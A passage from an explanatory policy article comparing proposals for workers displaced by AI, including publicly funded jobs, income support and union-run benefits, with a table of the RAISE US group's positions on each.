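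Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, wants the government to create jobs. Irwin and Brown summarize his plan as using revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for work in areas with unmet needs, such as caregiving, education and public services. His earlier essay, *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, distinguished between severe job disruption for millions of people and a future with far less work for humans overall. Retraining might be enough for the first, but the second would require new jobs or new sources of income.

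Sperling mainly argues against paying everyone an equal share of AI's gains, in cash or in stock. He thinks this undervalues what people get from work besides money. In the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt chose to employ people in public works even though his aides told him sending checks could be much cheaper. Sperling cites research that people who joined one of those programs, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives.

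He also argues that full employment gives workers bargaining power, because someone with two job offers can ask for more pay. If people receive a universal payment but there are too few jobs, they still compete for the openings.

He also argues that equal payments would use up the money for creating jobs. If taxes on AI raised $300 billion a year, dividing the money among roughly 340 million Americans would give each person about $880. The same sum would pay for 5 million jobs at $60,000 each, including benefits. The jobs would do far more for the people who got them, but the payments would also reach people who are too ill to work or who care for relatives without pay.

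Creating millions of useful jobs would be difficult. The government would have to find and supervise the work, and a laid-off accountant may not want to care for elderly people or be good at it. New public jobs could also draw staff away from nursing homes that are already short-staffed. Many people would need training first, so Sperling's plan would still need something like RAISE US. Maryland's service year is a very small, temporary version of the same idea.

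Representative Greg Casar made a similar proposal a month before RAISE US launched. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he warned of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression and called for a mass employment program funded by taxing AI. Unemployment is nowhere near that level, so the case for designing such a program in advance is much stronger than the case for spending on that scale now, which rests on a forecast.

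**Income support.** Raimondo and Holcomb reject a universal basic income, but cash support can take more limited forms. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason, until they find another. This avoids having to prove that AI caused a layoff. Jack Malde, who has studied workforce policy for the Bipartisan Policy Center, told the New York Times that long-term income support might be necessary even with better ways to move people between jobs, because work that seems safe now may not stay safe.

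Hertel-Fernandez wants unions to run a rebuilt system of unemployment benefits and retraining. Workers across the country would deal with a union when they lost a job, and might join or organize one later. Funds linked to unions already pay unemployment benefits in Denmark and Sweden. Such a system would be harder to set up in the United States, where only about one worker in ten belongs to a union, but it would give workers more say in retraining than two seats on an advisory board would.

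Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the possible responses into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. In the ordinary sense of those words, wage insurance is a buffer and a redeployment tax credit steers companies. RAISE US has announced nothing that would act as a brake. The table shows where RAISE US stands on the main alternatives.

| Remedy | Position of RAISE US or its founders |
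|---|---|
| Stronger safety net | Support it in general and want to test wage insurance, but haven't proposed a specific increase in unemployment benefits |
| Tax on technology companies to help workers | Raimondo endorsed the Kelly bill without mentioning its tax |
| Penalties for layoffs | Raimondo suggested them before the launch; RAISE US has announced only incentives |
| Publicly funded jobs | Support Maryland's service year; no clear position on a national program |
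| Universal basic income | Reject it |
| Public ownership of AI company shares | No clear position |
| Slower deployment of AI | Raimondo considers it unworkable |
| Benefits and retraining run by unions | No clear position |

Layoff penalties would be a good test of RAISE US's independence, because Raimondo has already suggested them and most of the group's funders would probably oppose them. The Policy Lab could study them without a company to host a pilot. States already charge many employers higher unemployment insurance taxes after layoffs, and the size of the increase varies by state. The lab could compare how employers respond across states and estimate whether a larger charge would prevent layoffs or mainly discourage hiring.
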